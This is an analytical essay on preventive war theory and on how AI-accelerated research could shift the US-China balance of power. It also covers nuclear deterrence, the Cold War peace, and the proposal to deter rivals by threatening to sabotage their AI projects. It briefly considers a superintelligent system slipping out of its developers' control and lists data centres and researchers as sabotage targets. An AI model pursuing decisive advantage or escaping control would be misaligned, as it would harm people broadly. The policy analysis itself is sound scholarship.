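Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year. Next year its rival will be stronger and will offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is its new, lower chance of winning minus 0.1.

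| Chance of winning next year | War now | Peace: this year plus next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The declining state keeps the peace if its chance of winning a war will fall to 0.5, but it attacks if that chance will fall to 0.2, even though its rival has offered it everything in dispute this year.

A different deal would leave both states better off than war. If the declining state got the whole prize this year and 0.4 of it next year, it would have 1.4, more than war offers. The rising state would have 0.6, while war would give it only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, if its costs are the same. But next year the rising state will be able to win with probability 0.8, and nobody can make it hand over 0.4 when 0.1 would be enough to avoid war. James Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In the 1995 article that explained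 how private information can cause war, he gave it as a separate cause that operates even when both sides know everything about each other's strength. The declining state may go to war without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Moderate changes in the cost of war make no difference here, because the declining state bears that cost if it fights now, and if it waits, its rival uses the same cost to drive down the later offer. A very large cost would make waiting the better choice. If war cost 0.5, fighting now would be worth 0.9, which is less than the state would get by taking 1 this year and surrendering everything next year.

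Adding a third power to the example illustrates Copeland's argument against bipolarity. Suppose the winner of a war is so exhausted that a bystander can take a quarter of its gains. War now is then worth 1.4 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.95, while peace is worth 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 1.05, so the declining state no longer attacks.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. One is war over something that affects which side will be stronger later. A government may refuse a small concession because conceding would weaken its position in every later negotiation. Control of Taiwan or advanced chips affects future strength, so both are harder to bargain over than tariffs.

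### Power and the division of benefits

In Powell's model in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), the danger of war depends on the gap between how power is divided and how benefits such as territory and influence are divided. Many scholars had thought that an even balance of power kept the peace, and others thought one dominant state did, but Powell argued that neither matters by itself.

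Suppose a state holds 70 per cent of the benefits and has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Neither side gains by fighting, because war does damage and would on average leave the division unchanged. If the state's chance of winning then falls to 40 per cent, its rival still holds only 30 per cent of the benefits but could expect the equivalent of 50 per cent from a war (60 per cent on average, less 10 for the damage it would suffer), so it demands more. The first state would like to concede just enough to avoid a war, but it doesn't know exactly how much damage its rival is willing to suffer. If it offers too little, they fight. An equal balance of power is therefore peaceful only where the benefits are roughly equal too.

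The danger in Powell's example comes from a rising state that wants more than it has. A similar idea is central to power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in *World Politics* (1958). He expected war when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. Organski and Jacek Kugler reported in *The War Ledger* (1980) that the leading contenders since the 1860s had fought only in periods when one was overtaking another, though about half of those periods passed without war. Copeland objects that a challenger that is gaining power should wait. The two theories are more compatible than this objection suggests, because a rising state that presses its demands too early can give a declining one a reason to attack.

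Applying Powell's result to the United States and China means asking what each would demand if AI made it stronger. The United States has alliances all around China's coast, and China wants Taiwan. A sudden American lead would let Washington settle such questions on its own terms. If China suddenly took the lead instead, the present arrangements in Asia would seem to favor the United States far too much.

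### How fast rankings change

Waltz's answer, in *Theory of International Politics*, was that the rankings of nations change slowly, because growth rates differ too little, and too unsteadily, to reorder states except in the long run. Even when China was growing fastest, its economy took roughly ten years to double relative to the American one. Governments have time to adjust to changes this slow.

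The reply is strong but incomplete. Suppose the prize in the earlier example is available every year for ten years, and a war in the first year decides who gets it in all ten. War is then worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 to the declining state. If its chance of winning falls by three percentage points in the next year, peace is worth 1 + 0.67 × 9 − 0.1 = 6.93, and the state waits. If the chance falls by five points, peace is worth 6.75, and the state attacks. When the stakes last many years, even a fairly gradual decline can be enough to make a state attack.

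History gives Waltz better support. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew the monopoly would end. A few prominent people proposed attacking the Soviet Union first, but President Truman refused. Copeland could reply that the United States still had by far the larger economy, so it did not expect a deep decline. It also had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of winning. Still, the monopoly ended without a war, which is some evidence against a theory that ties war to expected decline.

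The Soviet Union responded to its decline in the 1980s by making concessions. Copeland includes concessions in his list of responses, so this does not refute him, but it shows how many different outcomes his theory allows. Almost every government worries about decline, so a historian who looks for such worries before a war will usually find some.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Waltz's reply assumes that a country's power grows about as fast as its economy. This might no longer hold if AI takes over the research that produces better AI, since each improvement would then help to produce the next one sooner.

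The best evidence so far comes from one American company. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

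| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80 per cent |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making almost two years of progress in one. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores implied, which would make the recent jump partly an illusion. Or its competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests.

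In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Ben Lorica notes that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. But he also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had been more reserved. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in a private version that it had passed that level, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models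 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

A doubled pace of progress affects the balance of power only if the rival does not match it. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind. If American laboratories double their pace and Chinese ones stay at the old pace, the gap after a year equals eighteen months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the gap remains six months of progress at the old pace. Chinese developers also have AI to help with their research, but they have less compute to run it on.

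Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable way to protect a lead, but it means officials in Beijing can read that an American laboratory has doubled its pace without seeing most of what they would need to judge whether the claim is right or how long the acceleration will last. In Copeland's theory, a government's behavior depends on how deep and how certain it thinks its decline will be, and worried officials could easily assume the worst about both.

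### A sudden capability in cryptography

AI can abruptly produce something of military value. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms in current use.

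For Beijing, this is close to the situation in the worked example. The American government learned of the weaknesses before anyone else outside the companies. If the weaknesses could be used to read protected messages, the United States might have an advantage that China could not measure, and China would have no way to check an American promise not to use it.

The same episode shows why such an advantage may not last. Two companies made the discovery independently, so a third might make it soon. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which anyone can adopt, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. An attacker would have months or a few years before the most important targets switched, though it could still try to decrypt messages it had recorded earlier. Reading a rival's messages is also not enough to defeat its army. Britain read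 much of Germany's secret traffic in the Second World War and still needed years and powerful allies to win.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

The danger of preventive war is greatest when a government expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage. In the two-year example, such an advantage would leave the government with a chance of winning close to zero.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the arguments for expecting AI to give the leader a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He thinks the resulting military advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed state. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes conditions under which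 feedback makes a modest early lead compound into extreme economic dominance. Under those conditions, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later, which is also the logic of preventive war.

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, superintelligence would give one power a decisive military advantage only if it increased that power's strength very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that the leader could attack without suffering retaliation.

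In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the second requirement is very unlikely to hold. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random, which even a far more intelligent attacker could not predict without observing the random choice.

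Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. If AI made missiles useless, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or send them by sea. He adds that even a brilliantly designed weapon has to be funded and built, and people have to be trained to use it. He allows that AI could bring smaller gains, such as better targeting that helps China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan without threatening the survival of the United States.

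Superintelligence could be capable of things Fearon has not thought of, but he is reluctant to reason about abilities nobody can describe. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not explain how a superintelligence could find every submarine. Those who expect that to happen have the burden of explaining how it might.

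Theft could also shorten any lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that laboratories currently cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models. It cites the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a better model does not produce by itself. In a paper on resilience, RAND (2026) suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and misuse that follow.

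On this evidence, a decisive advantage within a few years is unlikely but possible, while a large temporary one is quite plausible. Leaders may not distinguish between the two. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that the risk of attack depends more on what governments believe about AI than on what it can actually do.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

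In a RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state with AGI would be stronger, would know what it stood to lose and would face a weaker target, whereas a state without it would have to attack a strong rival on the basis of a forecast. Copeland's theory supports this finding, because a monopolist is a strong state that could lose much of its power. The main reason for doubt is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

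The newsletter Import AI summarises the RAND research as finding that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar finding from a small RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated American government during an AI crisis. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Telling a government how much AI could change may therefore make it more careful with the technology but also more willing to attack a rival that has it.

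Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and even researchers as possible targets of an attack, which could range from open strikes to untraceable sabotage. Katzke and Futerman think a government might choose a limited attack in the hope that the war would stay limited too. Neither side wants a nuclear exchange, so the attacker might bet that its rival would not retaliate with full force. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which the threat of sabotage keeps every country's AI development slow, an idea close to the proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction. They doubt this arrangement would be stable unless each side could see the other's projects clearly.

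Rendall and colleagues argue that governments might not attack, because superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many leaders, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they add that Washington accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and use it better, in which case China would hurt itself by bombing the laboratories it hoped to learn from.

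The milder responses Copeland describes are already in use. American chip controls are an attempt to keep a lead that Washington fears losing, and to Beijing they look like an attempt to cause China's decline. The most worrying precedent is Japan in 1941. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and cut off those supplies that summer, when Japan had reserves for two years at most. The Japanese navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American navy and expected that ratio to fall to around 30 per cent by 1944. Japan attacked in December, although many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. It was not a strong state in Copeland's sense, so the case suggests that desperation can matter more than superiority. A country uses up its chips more slowly than its oil, and China is far less isolated than Japan was, but an embargo that seems certain to leave a country permanently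 behind can have the same effect.

### Making the future less frightening

Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers weaken the case for racing. If superintelligence would be decisive, a country that tried to build it first would give its rivals a reason to strike. It could avoid an attack if its rivals failed to notice the danger, if it kept the project secret, or if they thought they could still win. But a rival that had not noticed the danger would not be racing, so there would be little reason to race against it. A project of that size would be very hard to keep secret. And if the rival thought it could win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the results keeps pace, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

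They conclude that both countries would rather hold back together than race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The conclusion depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. If that were worth 9, the country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the country should race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

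A state can also discourage an attack without ending the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by trying. This would protect American laboratories, but it would not reduce China's fear of what they might build.

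*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses that fear by proposing that a leading state show its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. It argues that the rivals need not be fully convinced, and the two-year example supports this. Suppose the rising state promises 0.4 of next year's prize but would offer only 0.1 if it broke the promise. The declining state needs to expect at least 0.3 to keep the peace, so it will keep the peace if it thinks the promise is at least two-thirds likely to hold.

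American public statements have often made a promise of restraint harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and turn it into an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and Chinese leaders have spent decades trying to avoid its fate. They are unlikely to believe that a promise of restraint has a two-in-three chance of being kept while the people building the technology describe victory this way.

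Slower AI development would help even if neither government trusted the other. The declining state in the example attacks only when its chance of winning will drop below 0.4 before the next bargain. Waiting periods between generations of AI models, which Amodei now supports, would limit how far the balance of power could shift between bargains.

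## Nuclear weapons and geography as rival explanations of the Cold War peace

A declining power has less reason to start a war when it would lose more than it could gain, and nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses it would face. They may therefore explain the Cold War peace better than the number of great powers does. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the bipolar world began, so both great powers had nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. This makes it hard to tell whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace.

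### How Waltz changed his mind

In 1964 Waltz credited the Cold War peace mostly to bipolarity, noting that the world had two dominant powers before it had two nuclear arsenals. In 1979 he added that the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far stronger than any other country even without nuclear weapons. Both arguments are about where bipolarity came from, so they don't settle whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons did more to prevent a war afterwards.

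By 1988 Waltz doubted that bipolarity alone explained the peace, because the superpowers distrusted each other so deeply that one of their crises might well have led to war in an earlier age. He still thought the end of the multipolar world was a major reason for the peace, but he called nuclear weapons the other great force behind it. He also wrote that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero", whatever the number of great powers.

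A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the yearly risk of a great war among several great powers without nuclear weapons is 2 per cent, that having only two powers halves that risk, and that nuclear weapons cut it by 90 per cent.

| Chance of a great war within 45 years | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | 60% | 9% |
| Two great powers | 36% | 4% |

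Bipolarity halves the yearly risk in both columns, but it lowers the 45-year risk by 23 percentage points without nuclear weapons and only about 4 with them. Waltz could be right about how bipolarity works and still have overstated how much it matters when the great powers have nuclear weapons.

The change also caused trouble for his general theory, because nuclear weapons belong to individual states and are not part of the structure by which the theory explains war. MacDonald, in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?*, objects that Waltz's school cannot explain the absence of great-power war without relying on these weapons. In 2000 Waltz called them perhaps the greatest non-structural change in history, but pointed out that states still have to provide for their own security. This is a fair defence of his claim about anarchy, but it does not restore the importance of having only two powers.

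### Why the ability to strike back deters

A nuclear arsenal deters a nuclear attack only if enough of it would survive for the country to strike back. Countries try to secure this second-strike capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or putting them in hardened silos, so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all.

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons change how certain an attacker has to be of success. Suppose a country would gain 10 by conquering a neighbour and lose 10 if it were defeated in a conventional war. It gains on average from attacking if its chance of winning is better than even. If it would lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation, it gains on average only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1 per cent. The defender therefore doesn't have to convince the attacker that it would certainly retaliate.

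Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons should calm arms races. A country with conventional forces must keep comparing them with its rival's, but one that can already destroy its attacker gains no security from more warheads. The superpowers nevertheless had more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s, which Waltz said only their domestic affairs could explain.

Another explanation is that the United States wanted to protect its allies as well as itself. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of New York is easy to believe, but French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. American planners therefore looked for ways to limit the damage the Soviet Union could do, and this required far more weapons than simple retaliation.

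*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical essay in *The National Interest*, quotes Waltz's later, stronger claims that a minimal deterrent works as well as a maximal one and that nuclear weapons cancel out conventional superiority. These claims are hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. If a small arsenal makes a weak state safe from a strong one, the ranking of states by strength matters much less, and so does the number of great powers.

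### Gaddis on the long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the Cold War peace its usual name in a 1986 article, *The Long Peace*. He credited several causes. There were only two main powers, and they were far apart and had few economic ties. Satellites let each side watch the other's forces. The two governments also came to follow unwritten rules, such as avoiding direct combat and leaving each other's sphere of influence alone.

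Nuclear weapons were another cause on this list. According to an essay on E-International Relations, Gaddis thought they had reduced the optimism that leaders need to start a war. The German government of 1914 could imagine a quick victory, but no Soviet leader could imagine one without Moscow being destroyed.

Gaddis's account is probably closer to the truth than any single-cause explanation, but it is also harder to test. If the peace had six causes, it might have lasted without one of them, and nobody can say how many it needed. This matters for the United States and China because only some of these causes are present between them. They trade heavily, for example, and they disagree about whose sphere of influence Taiwan belongs to.

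### Mueller's case that the bomb was unnecessary

The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued in 1988 that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without the bomb. He gave four reasons:

- Everyone in power remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people almost entirely with conventional weapons.
- The two countries capable of starting another world war had won the last one, and each was largely content with what it held.
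- Soviet ideology favoured revolution, subversion and civil war over direct attacks on strong countries.
- Both sides believed that even a small clash could grow into another world war.

Mueller thinks American industry would have deterred Stalin by itself. If the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, the United States could still have mobilised behind two oceans and worn that army down, as it had worn down Japan. Stalin knew what American factories could do, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war.

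In *Quiet Cataclysm*, Mueller (1995) answered critics who pointed out that nuclear war would be far worse than the Second World War. He wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is more frightening than one from the fifth floor, but anyone who enjoys life avoids both. He also cited the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about his experience of two world wars and Kennedy was thinking about a book on how Europe had stumbled into war in 1914. But Khrushchev's letter also warned of "thermonuclear war", so it supports Mueller only in part.

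Mueller's own account of earlier wars weakens the comparison with the windows. He says that the leaders who started the two world wars expected to avoid long and destructive fighting, so they did not think they were jumping from the fifth floor. A conventional war becomes terrible over months or years, so a leader can hope to win before it does. That hope is much harder to sustain when nuclear weapons can destroy a country in an afternoon. The memory of the First World War did not stop the Second, and Waltz pointed out that states find even such painful lessons very hard to learn.

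Mueller's better reply is that nuclear weapons have sometimes failed to deter. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Neither attacker had nuclear weapons, but evidently neither expected a nuclear response. On his account, attackers are deterred by the belief that a fight will escalate. That seems right, though nuclear weapons make the worst outcome of escalation much worse.

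### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The best evidence comes from periods when only some of the proposed causes were present. The United States and the Soviet Union were already the two great powers during the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, and they did not fight. This fits Waltz's original argument, but it also fits Mueller's, since the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in World War II. Four years is also a short time in which to test either argument.

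After 1991 bipolarity disappeared for a generation, but the nuclear powers still avoided major wars with one another. This counts against the idea that bipolarity was essential to peace and gives more support to the nuclear explanation, although Mueller would have expected the same result.

India and Pakistan are not great powers, but their conflicts suggest that nuclear weapons limit wars more reliably than they prevent them. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a year later they fought a war in the mountains of Kargil that killed about a thousand soldiers. They fought again for four days in May 2025. Neither war grew into a full invasion, although the two countries had fought much larger wars before they had the bomb.

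Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a bigger problem for Mueller's argument, because he had described war among developed countries as obsolescent. He meant war on the scale of the Second World War or worse, so the invasion doesn't strictly refute him. But it showed that a developed country would still start a huge war for territory. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. NATO countries armed it but kept their troops out because they feared a wider war with Russia, and both Waltz and Mueller would have expected that restraint.

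On balance, nuclear weapons explain more of the peace since 1949 than bipolarity does, because they were present throughout and bipolarity was not. Mueller's causes may have been enough to keep the peace during the Cold War, but most of them are weaker between the United States and China. Hardly anyone in power remembers the Second World War. China wants Taiwan, so it is not content with the present situation. It also makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, against about a sixth for the United States, so American leaders can no longer count on outproducing their opponent. If those restraints have weakened, peace depends more on nuclear deterrence than it did in Stalin's time.

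### A rivalry across the sea

Geography also shaped the Cold War. The superpowers' most important front ran through Germany, where hundreds of thousands of soldiers faced each other across a land border. A Soviet advance of even 50 kilometres would have meant fighting American troops and could have threatened West Germany's survival, so neither side could easily imagine a small war there.

The Norwegian political scientist Øystein Tunsjø thinks East Asia is different. In *Another Long Peace?*, published in The National Interest, he accepts that the world is bipolar again and that this should make it more stable than the multipolar Europe of 1914. Graham Allison's book *Destined for War* found that twelve of sixteen power transitions over five centuries had ended in war. Tunsjø criticises Allison for ignoring the number of great powers. He says that all twelve wars took place in multipolar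 systems, and that the American-Soviet contest stayed peaceful.

But Tunsjø also argues that two bipolar worlds need not be equally stable. The United States and China compete mainly at sea. Water makes it hard for either to conquer the other or its main allies, so a third world war is unlikely. It also makes a limited war over sea lanes look less dangerous, and so more likely, because sinking ships doesn't bring an enemy army closer to anyone's capital.

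The idea resembles the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. If Tunsjø is right, the paradox should be stronger at sea, because fighting there would threaten both sides less.

The American political scientist Robert Ross had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same geography. In *The Geography of the Peace* (1999), he argued that China dominated the East Asian mainland and the United States the surrounding seas, and that neither could easily challenge the other's dominance. This division has since broken down. China now has more warships than any other country and has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea.

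The naval history of the Cold War also gives some reason to doubt Tunsjø. American and Soviet ships followed and sometimes bumped each other for decades without starting a war, and in 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to prevent accidents. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China released the American crew after eleven days. The only war the United States and China have fought was in Korea, on land.

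Tunsjø's distinction could be less useful for Taiwan, because a war that began in the surrounding waters might spread to the mainland. American commanders would want to attack the bases there that were launching missiles at their ships. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Beijing might think the attacks were meant to destroy its nuclear deterrent. If both governments understand this risk, they should be more careful about starting a small war, but one of them might not understand it until the fighting has begun.

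### Whether AI could find the weapons

AI might help an attacker find the weapons a country relies on to strike back. It could pick out the faint sound of a submarine from ocean noise, or search thousands of satellite images for missile trucks.

Detecting a submarine once is of little use to an attacker, because the submarine keeps moving. At a quiet speed of 5 knots, it covers about 9 kilometres in an hour. An hour after someone detects it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres. After a day, that area has grown to about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. An attacker would have to track every submarine at sea continuously, and AI cannot analyse sounds that no sensor has picked up.

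The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the main case that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide and greater accuracy was making them easier to destroy. They estimated that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent. AI would continue to improve sensing.

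An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the other side's weapons, disabling the systems that command them or shooting down the missiles after launch. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect AI to help with all three but think that physical and practical obstacles will probably keep any of them from being reliable enough. Fearon's argument that a disarming attack is difficult to coordinate supports their view. AI can also help the defender. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has argued that it could be very good at deception, for instance by creating false signals that confuse an enemy's sensors.

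*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) likewise expects nuclear deterrence to keep the United States and China from a major war, though it doesn't rule out a war over Taiwan. It says a perfect offensive weapon could change this if only one country had it, but that such a monopoly is unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads too fast. The spread of technology is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an attacker would need the monopoly only long enough to carry out one attack. Fearon's point that any new weapon still has to be funded and built is more reassuring.

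Command systems are the most worrying target. An attacker has to find and destroy each submarine separately, but a single attack on communications might keep many weapons from firing. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system that could pass on launch orders if its leaders had been killed. Backups like these make a disarming attack less tempting, but they also increase the risk that someone launches by mistake.

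China has more to fear than the United States. It has about 600 warheads against roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, and its submarines can reach the open Pacific only through narrow waters that American allies watch. It also trails in the AI that might be used to find submarines. It has responded by building hundreds of new silos, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

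The same estimate can alarm both an attacker and a defender. If an attack had a 95 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese weapon, an American president would think the remaining 5 per cent far too dangerous, but a Chinese leader would hardly feel safe with a 5 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. China might then put its missiles on higher alert, or plan to launch as soon as its radars detected an attack. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a successful first strike possible.

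### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists think AI could also create a new kind of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the idea is that each side would be deterred from bidding for dominance because its AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack.

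Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a country has a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds and keeps control of the system, and the result might be a disaster for both countries if it loses control. The rival should foresee the sabotage and not try to build superintelligence. They thought this already described the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect.

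The proposal differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack | A suspected bid for dominance |
| What a government has to detect | Missiles or explosions | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |
| When it has to act | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it can achieve | The destruction of the attacker | A delay of uncertain length |

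For MAIM to work, each government must be able to see a dangerous project in time, tell it apart from ordinary AI development and set it back far enough to matter. Its rival must also believe that the government would risk war to do this. And a country that holds back must expect to be left alone, or it gains nothing by holding back. To make these conditions more likely, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, keep large data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections.

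### The critics and the replies

Many critics doubt that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI work for deterrence to succeed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a country could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Later events have strengthened his case. Anthropic's December disclosures, for example, suggest that a data centre's size is a poor guide to what its owner is achieving.

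*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, argues that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that a project large enough to threaten the world would be hard to hide from spies. The Manhattan Project supports the second point. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through its security, and Ord expects important ideas would leak even from an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

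A second dispute is over where to draw the line. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that improves itself with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, argued that governments would need to act well before that point because they might have too little time afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence also worked without exact lines. It did, but a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have been obvious to everyone, whereas AI has been taking over AI research gradually. No government is known to have treated Anthropic's November announcement about its own threshold as a reason for sabotage.

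Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group in Washington, doubt that sabotage would be effective enough. A country that lost a data centre could move its work elsewhere, protect it better and become more determined to win. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that such attacks could lead to war.

A small example shows why the threat of sabotage might not be believed. Suppose a country counts permanently losing the AI race as a loss of 100 and a great war as a loss of 500, and that sabotage works half the time. If the rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to dominance, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 5, so it is worth trying only if the chance of causing a great war is below 1 per cent. If the chance of dominance is 90 per cent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 45, and the country can accept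 a risk of war of up to 9 per cent. The threat therefore becomes believable only when the project looks close to success, which may be too late to stop it.

Nuclear weapons make this problem worse. Hatz describes another proposal, by Seth Baum and colleagues, in which rival AI powers live in relative peace because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM. If China believed the United States would answer an attack on American data centres with a major attack, it could not easily restrain American laboratories by threatening sabotage.

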